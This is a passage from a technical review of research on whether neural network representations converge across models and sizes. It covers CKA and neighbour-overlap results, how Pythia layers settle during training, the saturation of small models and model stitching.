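Huh and colleagues work out one version of the claim for an idealised world made of distinct events. A learner in this world receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether the two occurred close together or were picked at random. If it learns this perfectly, its representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their overall probabilities. If two things occur together ten times as often as they would by coincidence, the logarithm is 2.3. If they occur together exactly as often as by coincidence, it is 0.

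Suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one caption. Two captions then occur together just as often as the two corresponding images, so an image model and a text model have the same dot products, up to a constant. Centring removes the constant, so linear CKA between the two models would be 1. The theory therefore predicts agreement on the whole arrangement of the inputs, a much stronger condition than sharing some nearest neighbours.

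Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph. Huh and colleagues themselves question how a photograph could convey a belief in freedom of speech, and they expect models to agree only as far as the information in their inputs overlaps.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also proposes three causes of convergence. Under the multitask scaling hypothesis, each task a model must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit all of them. If every task independently ruled out half of the candidates, ten tasks would leave about one in a thousand. The capacity hypothesis is that small networks can't express the best representation and learn different approximations to it, while large networks come closer to the optimum and so to each other. Large networks could still differ by fitting the data in different complicated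 ways, but the simplicity bias hypothesis is that training favours simple solutions, and more strongly in larger networks.

Size itself is a cause of convergence only under the capacity and simplicity bias hypotheses. The multitask hypothesis would apply equally to a small model that learned as many tasks. The capacity hypothesis assumes that there is essentially one best representation, but networks with nearly equal loss can arrange the same classes quite differently. The averaging argument for wide networks does not depend on this assumption, but it applies only to networks with the same design and training.

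### The 2024 experiments

The first experiment measured neighbour overlap (k = 10) between 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places. To measure competence, Huh and colleagues tested each model on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved many tasks were more similar to one another than models that solved few were.

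This is evidence about capability, but only weak evidence about size. Of the 78 models, 49 were 18-layer residual networks and 12 were 50-layer ones. These 61 networks differed mainly in their training data, which ranged from ordinary photographs to synthetic images. Only the other 17 models, all vision transformers, covered a wide range of sizes. A network trained on synthetic images might classify real photographs badly and represent them unusually because of its training data, regardless of its size.

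The second experiment compared vision transformers with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models received 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models received the captions. For each pair of models, the researchers reported the neighbour overlap of the most similar pair of layers. This overlap increased roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. It was highest for CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions.

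The scores reached only 0.16, meaning that even well-matched models shared about 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models.

The paper describes this result as convergence with both size and competence, but it plots only competence at predicting text. In these families, larger models generally predict text better, so the experiment can't separate size from competence.

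### The re-test with calibrated scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the vision–language experiment with 204 pairs of models from the same families, this time calibrating the scores. It then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability ranking.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
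|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one representation to best fit the other. CKNNA is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both models. The relationship with capability became much weaker for the two measures that depend on all the inputs, but persisted for the two that depend on neighbours.

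The trend became much weaker but did not disappear. The correlation was still 0.45, although the share of variation in CKA associated with capability fell from 74% to 20%. The same models also appear in many of the 204 pairs, so the correlation is less certain than it would be with 204 independent pairs.

These correlations measure how consistently a score rises, not how much. Huh and colleagues set CKA aside because its trend was very weak, yet its raw correlation here is 0.86. The two findings are compatible if CKA rises steadily by small amounts. Huh and colleagues based their case for convergence on neighbour overlap from the start, and that evidence held up after calibration.

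The re-test also covered video models of four sizes. Calibrated CKA between the video and language models showed no trend. Neighbour overlap rose clearly with the language models' capability only for the two larger video models. A small video model may therefore limit the agreement however capable the language model is, as the capacity hypothesis would predict.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

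*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives a weaker claim from these results, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis: as models become more capable, their representations converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

For example, suppose one network places six inputs on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101, and another places the same inputs at 0, 1, 100, 101, 10 and 11. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so neighbour overlap with k = 1 is perfect. But the second and third pairs have swapped places, and linear CKA is only 0.11. If two networks agree on all distances, however, they also agree on all neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one.

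To check whether models at least agree on the distances between neighbours, the researchers used a form of CKA that depends almost entirely on close pairs. After calibration, this measure showed no agreement. They acknowledge that similarity scores have no true scale to compare against, so their results can show whether there is evidence of convergence but can't prove that there is none. They also have no explanation for why neighbourhoods would converge when the overall geometry doesn't.

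*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes the claim that the overall geometry fails to converge. The problem is that, in the search for the best layer pair, the calibration threshold comes from the highest shuffled score anywhere in the two models, which can come from layers unrelated to the actual match. Suppose the best-matching layers have a CKA of 0.50, while another pair of layers reaches 0.40 by chance. The calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.17. If the match improves to 0.52 in a larger model but the chance level of the other layers rises to 0.46, the calibrated score falls to 0.11.

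This seems to happen in practice. In the first LLaMA family, which has only four sizes, calibration turned an upward trend in CKA (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85), and the researchers could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers, halfway through the language model or at its end, calibration did not reverse the trend. This fits the finding that unbiased CKA, which corrects each layer pair separately, still rose with language ability. These results don't establish global convergence, but they do mean the lost CKA trend is weak evidence against it.

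You and colleagues tested distances more directly. They gave each neighbour that two models share a weight of

exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are its distances in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets how much disagreement the test tolerates. With τ = 1, a neighbour that is twice as far away in one model as in the other still counts for half. With τ = 0.01, a difference of only 10% reduces its weight to less than 0.0001. As τ became smaller, the scores fell and their rise with model capacity flattened out. Larger models are therefore not converging on nearly identical distances. The strict settings demand agreement to within about 1% or less, however, so they can't show whether distances are becoming roughly similar.

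Their measure for the whole collection, the overlap between trees joining all the inputs, did rise with model size. But each of these trees must contain the link from every input to its nearest neighbour, and *From Plato to Aristotle* found that these links made up about 88% of the shared links in its vision–language pairs. The other shared links were more numerous than expected by chance but had no established trend with size. The tree measure therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap again, and adds little evidence that larger-scale structure converges.

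### Larger collections of images and captions

Koepke and colleagues tested whether neighbour overlap on about 1,000 inputs shows only coarse agreement. They kept the same 1,024 queries but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections, of up to 15 million captioned images. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, with a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. When they counted each query's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10), the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. It stayed stable when they instead kept k at about 1% of the collection, as in the original experiment.

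The same thing happened to the trend with capability. In a collection of one million items, stronger language models no longer shared more of their ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2 than weaker ones did. The trend returned when the researchers used the nearest 1% instead.

*From Plato to Aristotle* points out that some decline is unavoidable because a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance as the collection grows. For a photograph of a car, the nearest of 1,024 images may be just another vehicle. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same make of car. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) also cautions that overlaps are hard to compare directly when the number of inputs or neighbours differs.

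But with the larger collections, two vision models or two language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. Models trained on the same kind of data therefore share fine distinctions that vision and language models don't have in common. The results count against convergence on a single representation for all kinds of data, but are consistent with convergence within each kind.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs and found that agreement stopped improving at about 100 to 250 words. Image and text models agreed 83–92% as well as two vision models did when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as well when measured by the correlation between the two models' rankings of all distances. CKA depends mostly on the few strongest directions, which separate broad categories, so it misses much of the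 disagreement.

The researchers also tested whether the 2024 trend continued in newer models, using 55 language models in all. They fitted a line to the original models and used it to predict the newer models' overlap with DINOv2. The trend did not continue on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, where the predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). It partly continued on two measures closer to next-word prediction (R² of 0.30 and 0.49). Agreement with vision models therefore seems to follow how well a language model predicts ordinary text, and to level off as models improve at reasoning. However, the vision models stayed the same throughout, and agreement might level off at a higher point with better ones.

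### How much do language models agree with one another?

Wu and Khosla compared how 16 language models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, rank the distances between sentences. The correlation between the models' rankings was about 0.53 overall, but only about 0.10 among each sentence's 50 nearest neighbours out of 10,000. Widening the neighbourhood to 2,000 sentences raised the correlation to 0.31.

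Agreement is therefore weakest among close neighbours. This can be consistent with the Aristotelian hypothesis, because Wu and Khosla measured the level of agreement, averaged over all their pairs of models, while the re-test of the Platonic hypothesis measured how agreement changes with capability. For example, suppose two weak models have a local correlation of 0.06 and two strong ones 0.14, while the global correlation is 0.53 for both pairs. Only local agreement would rise with capability, but it would still be far lower than global agreement. Wu and Khosla make the same distinction.

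The studies also measure different things within a neighbourhood. Wu and Khosla's correlation depends on how the models rank the distances among nearby sentences, as well as on which sentences are neighbours. A low correlation is consistent with the finding that models agree on which sentences are neighbours but not on the distances between them, although selecting only close pairs also lowers the correlation for statistical reasons.

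Some of the agreement has little to do with meaning. The correlation was 0.31 for lists of made-up words, compared with 0.38 for lists of real words and 0.34 for grammatical sentences with made-up words. In another experiment, one model received the original sentences and the other received altered versions. Adding or removing a negation, as in "nobody is riding" and "a person is riding", cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Scrambling the word order cut it from 0.47 to 0.22, so the agreement depends on more than which words each sentence contains. But swapping who did what to whom hardly changed the correlation, so the structure the models share is a rather incomplete model of reality.

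### Could shared data and tasks explain the agreement?

Large models often learn similar tasks from the same websites, books and encyclopaedias. This could make their representations similar without bringing them closer to a uniquely correct one.

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested how overlap in training data affects the similarity of pairs of small networks. When two image networks shared all their training images instead of none, CKA rose from 0.45 to 0.57 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.49 to 0.61 on another dataset of small photographs. For small language models trained on Shakespeare, it rose from about 0.80 to 0.87. Both networks in each pair had the same design, so differences in width can't have produced the increases.

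Most of the similarity was therefore present even when the networks shared no training examples. The data could still have caused it, because the separate training sets came from the same source and had the same classes. Similarity between two language models trained on different halves of the internet could likewise come from what their data has in common.

Shared tasks had a larger effect in the experiment with coloured shapes and digits. CKA was near 0 when one network classified shapes and the other digits, and rose to about 0.65 when both classified shape, digit and colour together. This supports the multitask hypothesis, although the more detailed labels may account for part of the rise. In another experiment, networks learned different selections of the CIFAR-100 classes, and CKA on CIFAR-100 images fell by about 0.11 as the selections overlapped more, contrary to the general pattern.

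To compare the causes, Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 for both together. These figures come from different datasets and sets of models, so they only roughly indicate which cause matters more.

Shared data and tasks can explain high agreement between models more easily than they can explain why agreement would rise with size. Models in one family usually train on much the same data with the same objective, whatever their size. If the larger models agree more, something else must contribute, such as their ability to learn more from that data.

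Shared architecture is another possible source of similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the agreement to shared design. The trained models' similarity may be left over from before training, or training may have replaced one common structure with another. Comparing the two averages can't distinguish these possibilities. But since untrained models can also have a high CKA, a high CKA between trained models is not by itself evidence that they learned the same things.

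### Models of molecules and materials

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested for convergence outside language and photographs by comparing 59 models that process molecules, materials or proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, others take a chemical formula written as a string of characters, and a few are general language models.

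Models that take different kinds of input had somewhat similar representations, and the highest similarity scores between string-based and three-dimensional models exceeded the highest reported between language and vision models. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones were more similar to UMA Medium, the most accurate. This resembles the pattern in vision models, but comparing models with one chosen model is a narrower test than comparing all the good ones with each other. MACE-OFF was a clear exception, since it predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other strong models.

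On familiar inputs, training data affected similarity more than design did. For example, an eSEN model was more similar to a model of a different design, EquiformerV2, trained on the same data than to another eSEN model trained on different data. On molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models performed poorly, and their representations became more alike by global measures because they all lacked much the same information. On these molecules, the models grouped by design instead of by training data. High similarity can therefore reflect shared failure, and Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's models don't yet encode a truly universal structure.

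Size mattered less. Models in the same family had similar representations even when one was several times larger than another. Size also can't explain many of the differences in accuracy, since the eight Orb v3 models all have about 25 million parameters and differ in training data and method. As in the 2024 vision experiment, the evidence mainly links convergence to better performance, and making a model larger isn't always the easiest way to improve it.

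## Do larger models settle into their final representations sooner?

The comparisons between models so far have mostly involved networks that had finished training. Another claim about size is that the layers of larger models reach their final representations earlier in training. To test this, researchers save copies of a network as it trains, called checkpoints, and compare each layer at every checkpoint with the same layer at the last one. This differs from measuring agreement across models, which compares separately trained networks.

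Early settling and similarity between runs do not imply each other. Two runs could settle early on representations that have little in common, or they could resemble each other throughout training while both keep changing. A settling score compares each checkpoint with the last one, so it always ends at 1. It can therefore show how soon a layer approached its final state, but not whether the layer would have stayed there with more training.

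### Early layers settle first

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared every layer at each stage of training with every layer at the end. Layers closer to the input generally reached their final representations first, although the very top layers were an exception.

This suggested a way to save computation, which the researchers called Freeze Training. They stopped updating each layer of the convolutional network at a time proportional to its depth, so layer 3 of 10 would stop after 30% of training. The procedure also seemed to help the networks generalise.

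Morcos and colleagues found the same order in recurrent language models, using PWCCA. Within a layer, they also compared the 100 directions that had changed least between an early checkpoint and the midpoint of training with the 100 that had changed most. The first group remained stable, while the second quickly became unrelated to the layer's activations. A layer can thus settle in some directions and keep drifting in others, so its similarity score depends on how the measure weights each direction.

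*The geometric anatomy of capability acquisition in transformers* (2026) tracked a collapse of representations onto fewer dimensions at the start of training. In 28 of 32 combinations of task and model, the collapse spread from the last layers towards the first, the reverse of the order in the earlier results. This doesn't contradict those results, because a collapse at the start of training is not an approach to the final state.

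### Five sizes of Pythia

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) compared how representations settle during training in five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All five were trained for 143,000 steps on the version of the data without near-duplicates. Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feedforward block, or MLP, and both add their output to the residual stream. Using text from the last training batch, the paper computed linear CKA between each block's output at a checkpoint and its output at the end of training.

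After 20% of training, the average score in the 2.8B model was about 0.8 for MLP blocks and 0.7 for attention blocks. In the 70M and 160M models, it was about 0.5. The larger models also approached their final state more steadily. Early layers settled first at every size. The larger models had higher averages because more of their later layers also settled early. In the small models, later layers reached their final state only towards the end of training.

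Diehl Martinez and colleagues conclude that nearly all layers of the larger models stabilise within the first 20% of training. That is a generous reading of these scores. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so 0.8 corresponds to 37° and 0.7 to 46°, compared with 60° for a score of 0.5. The larger model was closer to its final state but still some way from it. The scores also describe what each block adds to the residual stream, which could settle at a different rate.

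### Effective rank

To look for a reason, the researchers examined the weight matrix through which each block writes to the residual stream. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. If only a few are large, the block writes mainly along a few directions. The effective rank expresses this as a number of directions:

ER = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ,

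where σₖ is the k-th singular value. Dividing by the number of available dimensions gives the proportional effective rank, which makes models of different widths comparable.

A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4 and a proportional effective rank of 1. If the singular values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares pₖ are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The effective rank is then exp(0.94) = 2.56, and the proportional effective rank is 0.64.

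The weights of larger models had a slightly higher proportional effective rank, which levelled off early. In smaller models it kept falling, especially in the later layers. To test whether this was related to settling, the researchers classified a layer as settling early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training, and its weights as high in rank if their proportional effective rank was at least 0.95 at the end. They also classified each layer's gradients, which are used to update the weights, as high or low in rank relative to those of the model's other layers. They then computed the Matthews correlation, which is 1 if two yes-or-no classifications always agree and 0 if they are unrelated.

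| Early settling compared with high rank of | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Attention gradients | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| MLP weights | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| MLP gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The correlations are mostly weaker in larger models, and for MLP weights the correlation nearly disappears at 2.8B. The perfect correlations in the 70M model come from only six layers. If three of the six settled early and three had a high rank, the two groups would match by chance one time in 20. A layer's position alone could also produce a correlation, because early layers settle first and the later layers of small models lose rank. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the link as purely correlational, and propose raising the effective rank of layers directly to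 see whether they settle faster.

It is also unclear why a higher effective rank would raise CKA. If the inputs to the example matrix are uncorrelated and have equal variance, its outputs have variances of 49, 1, 1 and 1, so the effective dimension that matters for CKA is only 1.12. The three weak directions raise the effective rank from 1 to 2.56 but hardly affect CKA.

### Could the scores favour wide models?

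Plain CKA can be too high for wide layers when there are few inputs. The last training batch contains 1,024 sequences of 2,049 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. If the researchers used all of them, the Gaussian formula gives a chance baseline of only 0.001 for the 2.8B model, whose width is 2,560. They don't report how many they used, but they may have used a sample, because storing one block's activations for the whole batch would take about 21 GB in single precision and their server had 32 GB of memory.

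Suppose they used one token per sequence, and the true similarity was 0.25 at both sizes. With 1,024 inputs, the score would be 0.50 for the 70M model (width 512) and 0.79 for the 2.8B model. This difference is close to the reported one.

However, the published correlations make such a large bias unlikely. They would be undefined if every layer of the 2.8B model had reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training, so some layers must have scored lower, whereas the Gaussian baseline for 1,024 inputs would be 0.71. Width could still inflate the scores by a smaller amount. With 10,000 inputs, a true similarity of 0.50 would appear as 0.52 in the 70M model and 0.60 in the 2.8B model. Using unbiased CKA would remove this doubt.

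Even if the difference is real, we can't attribute it to width or depth from this experiment, because larger Pythia models are both wider and deeper and have lower peak learning rates. Lower learning rates might reduce how much the representations change after the first 20% of training, although the same change to every weight has a larger combined effect in a wider layer. In theory, wider networks stay close to their infinite-width limit for longer, but they don't necessarily settle sooner, because representations in that limit also change during training.

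### The choice of endpoint

Settling scores also depend on when and how training ends. Pythia's learning rate rises briefly, then follows a cosine curve down, falling slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Ignoring the initial rise, if the rate fell to zero, the first 20% of steps would account for 39% of the sum of all the learning rates, and the last 20% for 1.3%. Every layer would therefore look settled near the end, because training would barely change the weights. The schedule has the same shape at every model size, so it doesn't explain why scores differ between sizes. But a longer run would have a different final state, so the same early checkpoint could get a different score.

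The same fraction of training also represents very different amounts of data relative to model size. All the models were trained on about 300 billion tokens. After 20% of training, the 70M model had processed about 860 tokens per parameter and the 2.8B model about 21. The 70M model had already trained on plenty of data for its size by then, so its low score could reflect changes that came much later.

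### Small models that get worse

One such change is saturation, a decline in performance late in training. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters rose again late in training, even on text from their own training data. The final version of Pythia-160M did worse on a range of tests than its best earlier checkpoint.

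| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-easy (school science questions) | 46.5% | 43.2% |
| Lambada (the last word of a passage) | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| StoryCloze (the right ending for a story) | 59.6% | 57.2% |

If a model gets worse late in training, its earlier checkpoints may all look unsettled when compared with the final one, even if they were stable at the time. Comparing each checkpoint with both the best and the last would help distinguish slow early learning from late decline.

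Godey and colleagues attribute saturation to the softmax bottleneck. A language model multiplies its last hidden representation by an unembedding matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. In a model of width d, the scores for all possible contexts lie in a space of at most d dimensions. Suppose d is 1 and three tokens have the weights −1, 0 and 1. The third token gets the highest score if the hidden activation is positive, and the first if it is negative. The second can never be the single most likely token. Increasing the width loosens such restrictions.

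To estimate how much width is enough, the researchers froze several pretrained models and trained a new unembedding matrix of limited rank for each. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. In the small Pythia models, the singular values of the unembedding matrix gradually evened out during training, then abruptly became very unequal around the time performance fell. The last layer's representations of different tokens also began to point in similar directions.

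The bottleneck limits a narrow model's performance equally throughout training, so it can't by itself explain why a model gets worse after improving. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, also found counterexamples. They trained a 14-million-parameter model in the style of OLMo, another open family, to match Pythia-14M. The only difference in design was that its attention and MLP blocks worked in sequence instead of in parallel. Its loss didn't rise late in training, and its effective rank didn't collapse. A second version, trained on fewer tokens and in smaller batches, had a much lower effective rank, but its loss didn't rise either.

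So neither a narrow width nor a low effective rank is enough to cause saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's parallel blocks contribute to it. Across 108 small models, they found that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix depended strongly on batch size and on weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. If saturation is partly specific to Pythia, the slow settling of its small models may be too. Repeating the settling experiment on small OLMo models would test this.

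### Other measures of settling

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, tracked when representations settle during training in the 70M, 160M and 410M Pythia models, without using CKA. For each layer and checkpoint, they built a dictionary of example activations by going through a text and adding any activation that a combination of existing entries couldn't reproduce closely. Each entry comes from a particular token in the text, so entries in different dictionaries can be matched by token. The similarity of two dictionaries is the number of entries they share divided by the total number of distinct entries across the two. If two dictionaries of 1,000 entries each share 800, their similarity is 800/1,200, or 0.67.

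Only the first two layers settled, with scores approaching 1 in the last third of training. Among the other layers, later ones had lower scores just before training ended. This supports the finding that early layers settle first, but the experiment included no large models, so it doesn't test the claim about size. The measure may also be stricter than CKA, because a small change can push an activation across the threshold for inclusion and alter the dictionary. But the measure matched corresponding layers of separately trained GPT-2 medium models 89% of the time, compared with 61% for linear CKA.

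In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026), Xu did find a difference between small and large models. Xu tested whether the distances between a layer's representations reflect the directions that the unembedding matrix uses more than they reflect random sets of directions. In Pythia models with a width of 1,024 or less, this alignment gradually disappeared from the late layers during training, even while the loss was still improving. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. In the small models, a few dominant directions had moved away from those the unembedding matrix uses, and removing these dominant directions restored the alignment.

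This fits the finding that the late layers of small models keep changing. The dividing line falls between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, which have the same peak learning rate. The 1B model is wider but has fewer layers, so neither extra depth nor a lower learning rate can explain why it kept the alignment. The cause could be its greater width or its larger number of parameters.

In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) altered the final hidden states of ten language models along the directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These alterations moved the token scores less than random alterations of the same length did, yet changed the predictions several times as much. A representation that looks settled by CKA could therefore still be changing in ways that affect the model's predictions.

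*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* measured the effective rank of representations during training in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo models of up to 7 billion. The rank fell sharply at first, then rose substantially before a phase of compression, so the representations did not move steadily toward their final form. They could still settle early as measured by CKA if the later changes are mostly in directions with little variance.

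### When do separate runs come to agree?

Separately trained networks seem to develop similar representations long before those representations settle. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared image networks after each of their first ten epochs on ImageNet, measuring how well a rotation could match one network's activations to another's. Most of the agreement was present after the first epoch, well before accuracy peaked. Vision transformers and networks trained without labels followed the same pattern. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared inputs, architecture and early training matter more for agreement than the final solution to the task.

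But one epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million images, so the networks could already have learned much about the task. The researchers did not determine when agreement arose within that epoch, and they acknowledge that their measures may miss later changes. Training raised average agreement in the deeper half of the networks to nearly six times its initial level.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared separate runs of Pythia-160M. Agreement between runs peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens, or about 3% of training, then levelled off or fell slightly. Yet after 20% of training, the blocks of a 160M model had a CKA of about 0.5 with their own final state. These figures come from different measures and inputs, but they suggest that agreement between runs can peak long before the representations in any run have settled.

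Whether separately trained models' predictions become more alike late in training depends on model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Between about steps 16 and 256, the runs became much more alike as they learned how common each token was. They then diverged until about step 2,000, when they were starting to use context, even though their predictions were all improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, and the largest did so fastest. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Runs agreed well on common tokens and on words such as "the", but on rare tokens they were further apart at the end of training than at the start.

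## Do similar representations mean that two models compute alike?

Two networks can have identical hidden representations and still compute different things. Suppose a layer in each has two units, one active for pictures of animals and the other for pictures taken outdoors. The next layer in one network uses only the animal unit to sort pictures into animals and objects, while the next layer in the other uses only the outdoor unit to sort them into indoor and outdoor scenes. Linear CKA between the two-unit layers is 1, because it compares only their activations, not the weights that follow. A high score therefore shows at most that the later layers of both networks have the same information available.

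### Agreement on problems that models fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang tested whether models with similar representations also reason similarly. They gave 16 language models 800 problems, 200 each on school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The main comparison covered 14 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They classed a problem as hard if at most 4 of these models solved it, and as easy if at least 10 did.

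| Comparison | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models, hard problems | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Trained models, easy problems | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Trained models, all problems | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Untrained models, all problems | 0.864 | 0.592 |

Usama and Chang found that models' representations were less similar on problems the models solved than on problems they failed, the opposite of what we would expect if models converged by representing reality correctly. The gap was about as large when they added two models with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters. In six models, they also found that attention was spread more evenly over the prompt when problems were harder. They suggest that this brings each model's representation closer to a plain average of the text, which leaves less room for differences. They conclude that language models share a way of encoding their input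 but not a way of reasoning about it.

### Chance, subject matter and outliers

The study used plain CKA on only 201 hard and 224 easy problems. For unrelated layers of 2,048 units, the Gaussian formula gives chance baselines of 0.91 and 0.90, both above the reported scores. The real baselines must be lower, because a few directions hold much of the variance in trained models, but the absolute scores mean little without a correction. Under the same formula, the unequal group sizes account for a difference of at most 0.03 at any width, so they can't explain the whole gap between the scores. Neighbour overlap, which has a chance level of 0.05 or less, was also higher on hard problems.

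The mixture of subjects in each group is a bigger concern. Any model will represent arithmetic problems differently from unfinished stories, so a group that mixes the two more evenly will tend to have a higher CKA. Within single subjects, CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for everyday situations, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These differences average 0.02, compared with a difference of 0.067 when all subjects are pooled. Usama and Chang attribute the mathematics result to the small number of correct ways to do arithmetic, which would force successful models to compute alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and acknowledge that it needs a separate test.

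The high similarity between untrained models probably comes from the words in the prompts. Before training, a transformer represents each word by a random vector, and its attention averages these vectors almost evenly, so two prompts that share many words get similar representations in any untrained model. Training could lower the score by making models respond to different properties of the text. It could also give each model a few dominant directions unrelated to those of the others, as in wide image networks with a block structure. Recomputing the scores without the dominant directions would help distinguish these explanations.

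Usama and Chang also divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The drop suggests that models diverge as they prepare an answer, but 0.274 is hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that the same paper reports for deep layers in another comparison.

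Their causal test began with a classifier that used one model's activations to predict whether that model's answer would be right. The classifier was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers then removed from a model's activations the directions that best predicted correctness, and only 1.5% of answers changed. That figure comes from the five problems that all 14 models solved, so it represents about one changed answer in 70 if every model took part. In a wider test on problems that at least 10 models solved, 5.5% of answers changed.

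Usama and Chang take this to mean that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. However, a direction can predict success without helping the model find the answer. For example, if a model is better at science than at mathematics, the subject alone predicts success, and removing that information need not change any answers. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether models use the other information they share.

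### Joining two networks

Model stitching is a more direct test, because it makes one network work with another's representation. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, extended a method that Lenc and Vedaldi had introduced in 2015. They took the first ℓ layers of network B and the layers after ℓ of network A, and put a small joining layer s between them. Training adjusted only s. The stitching penalty is the performance that A loses:

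penalty = minₛ L(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ B₍≤ℓ₎) − L(A),

where L is the error on test images and ∘ means that the output of the part on the right becomes the input of the part on the left. In convolutional networks, s recombined the channels separately at each position, so it could not move information around the image. Between two layers of 64 channels, this takes 64 · 64 = 4,096 weights, out of about 11 million in an 18-layer residual network.

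A low CKA score is poor evidence that two networks compute differently. When the early layers of one network were joined to the later layers of another with the same design from a separate training run, error on CIFAR-10 rose by at most about 3 percentage points, whichever layer they were joined at. This was true even of 164-layer networks, although Nguyen and colleagues found blocks of layers at that depth with very low CKA between runs. The layer that joins the two networks can discard a dominant direction that the later layers don't need, even though that direction can determine the CKA score.

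Bansal and colleagues tested width by training an 18-layer network at 0.25, 1 and 2 times the standard width. Narrower networks became more accurate when they received the early representations of wider ones, but the reverse did not help. CKA between the narrowest and widest networks was 0.7 to 0.9, but CKA is symmetric, so it can't show which of two representations is more useful. More training data and longer training also produced representations that improved weaker networks. Wider networks seem to learn better versions of representations that narrower ones can use, though the wider networks' later layers may use them differently.

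### Does the joining layer do the work?

A joining layer with enough freedom could turn almost any representation into a useful one. To check whether theirs did, Bansal and colleagues joined the early layers of an untrained network to the later layers of a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when they joined the networks at a late layer, so the joining layer could not make a good representation out of untrained features.

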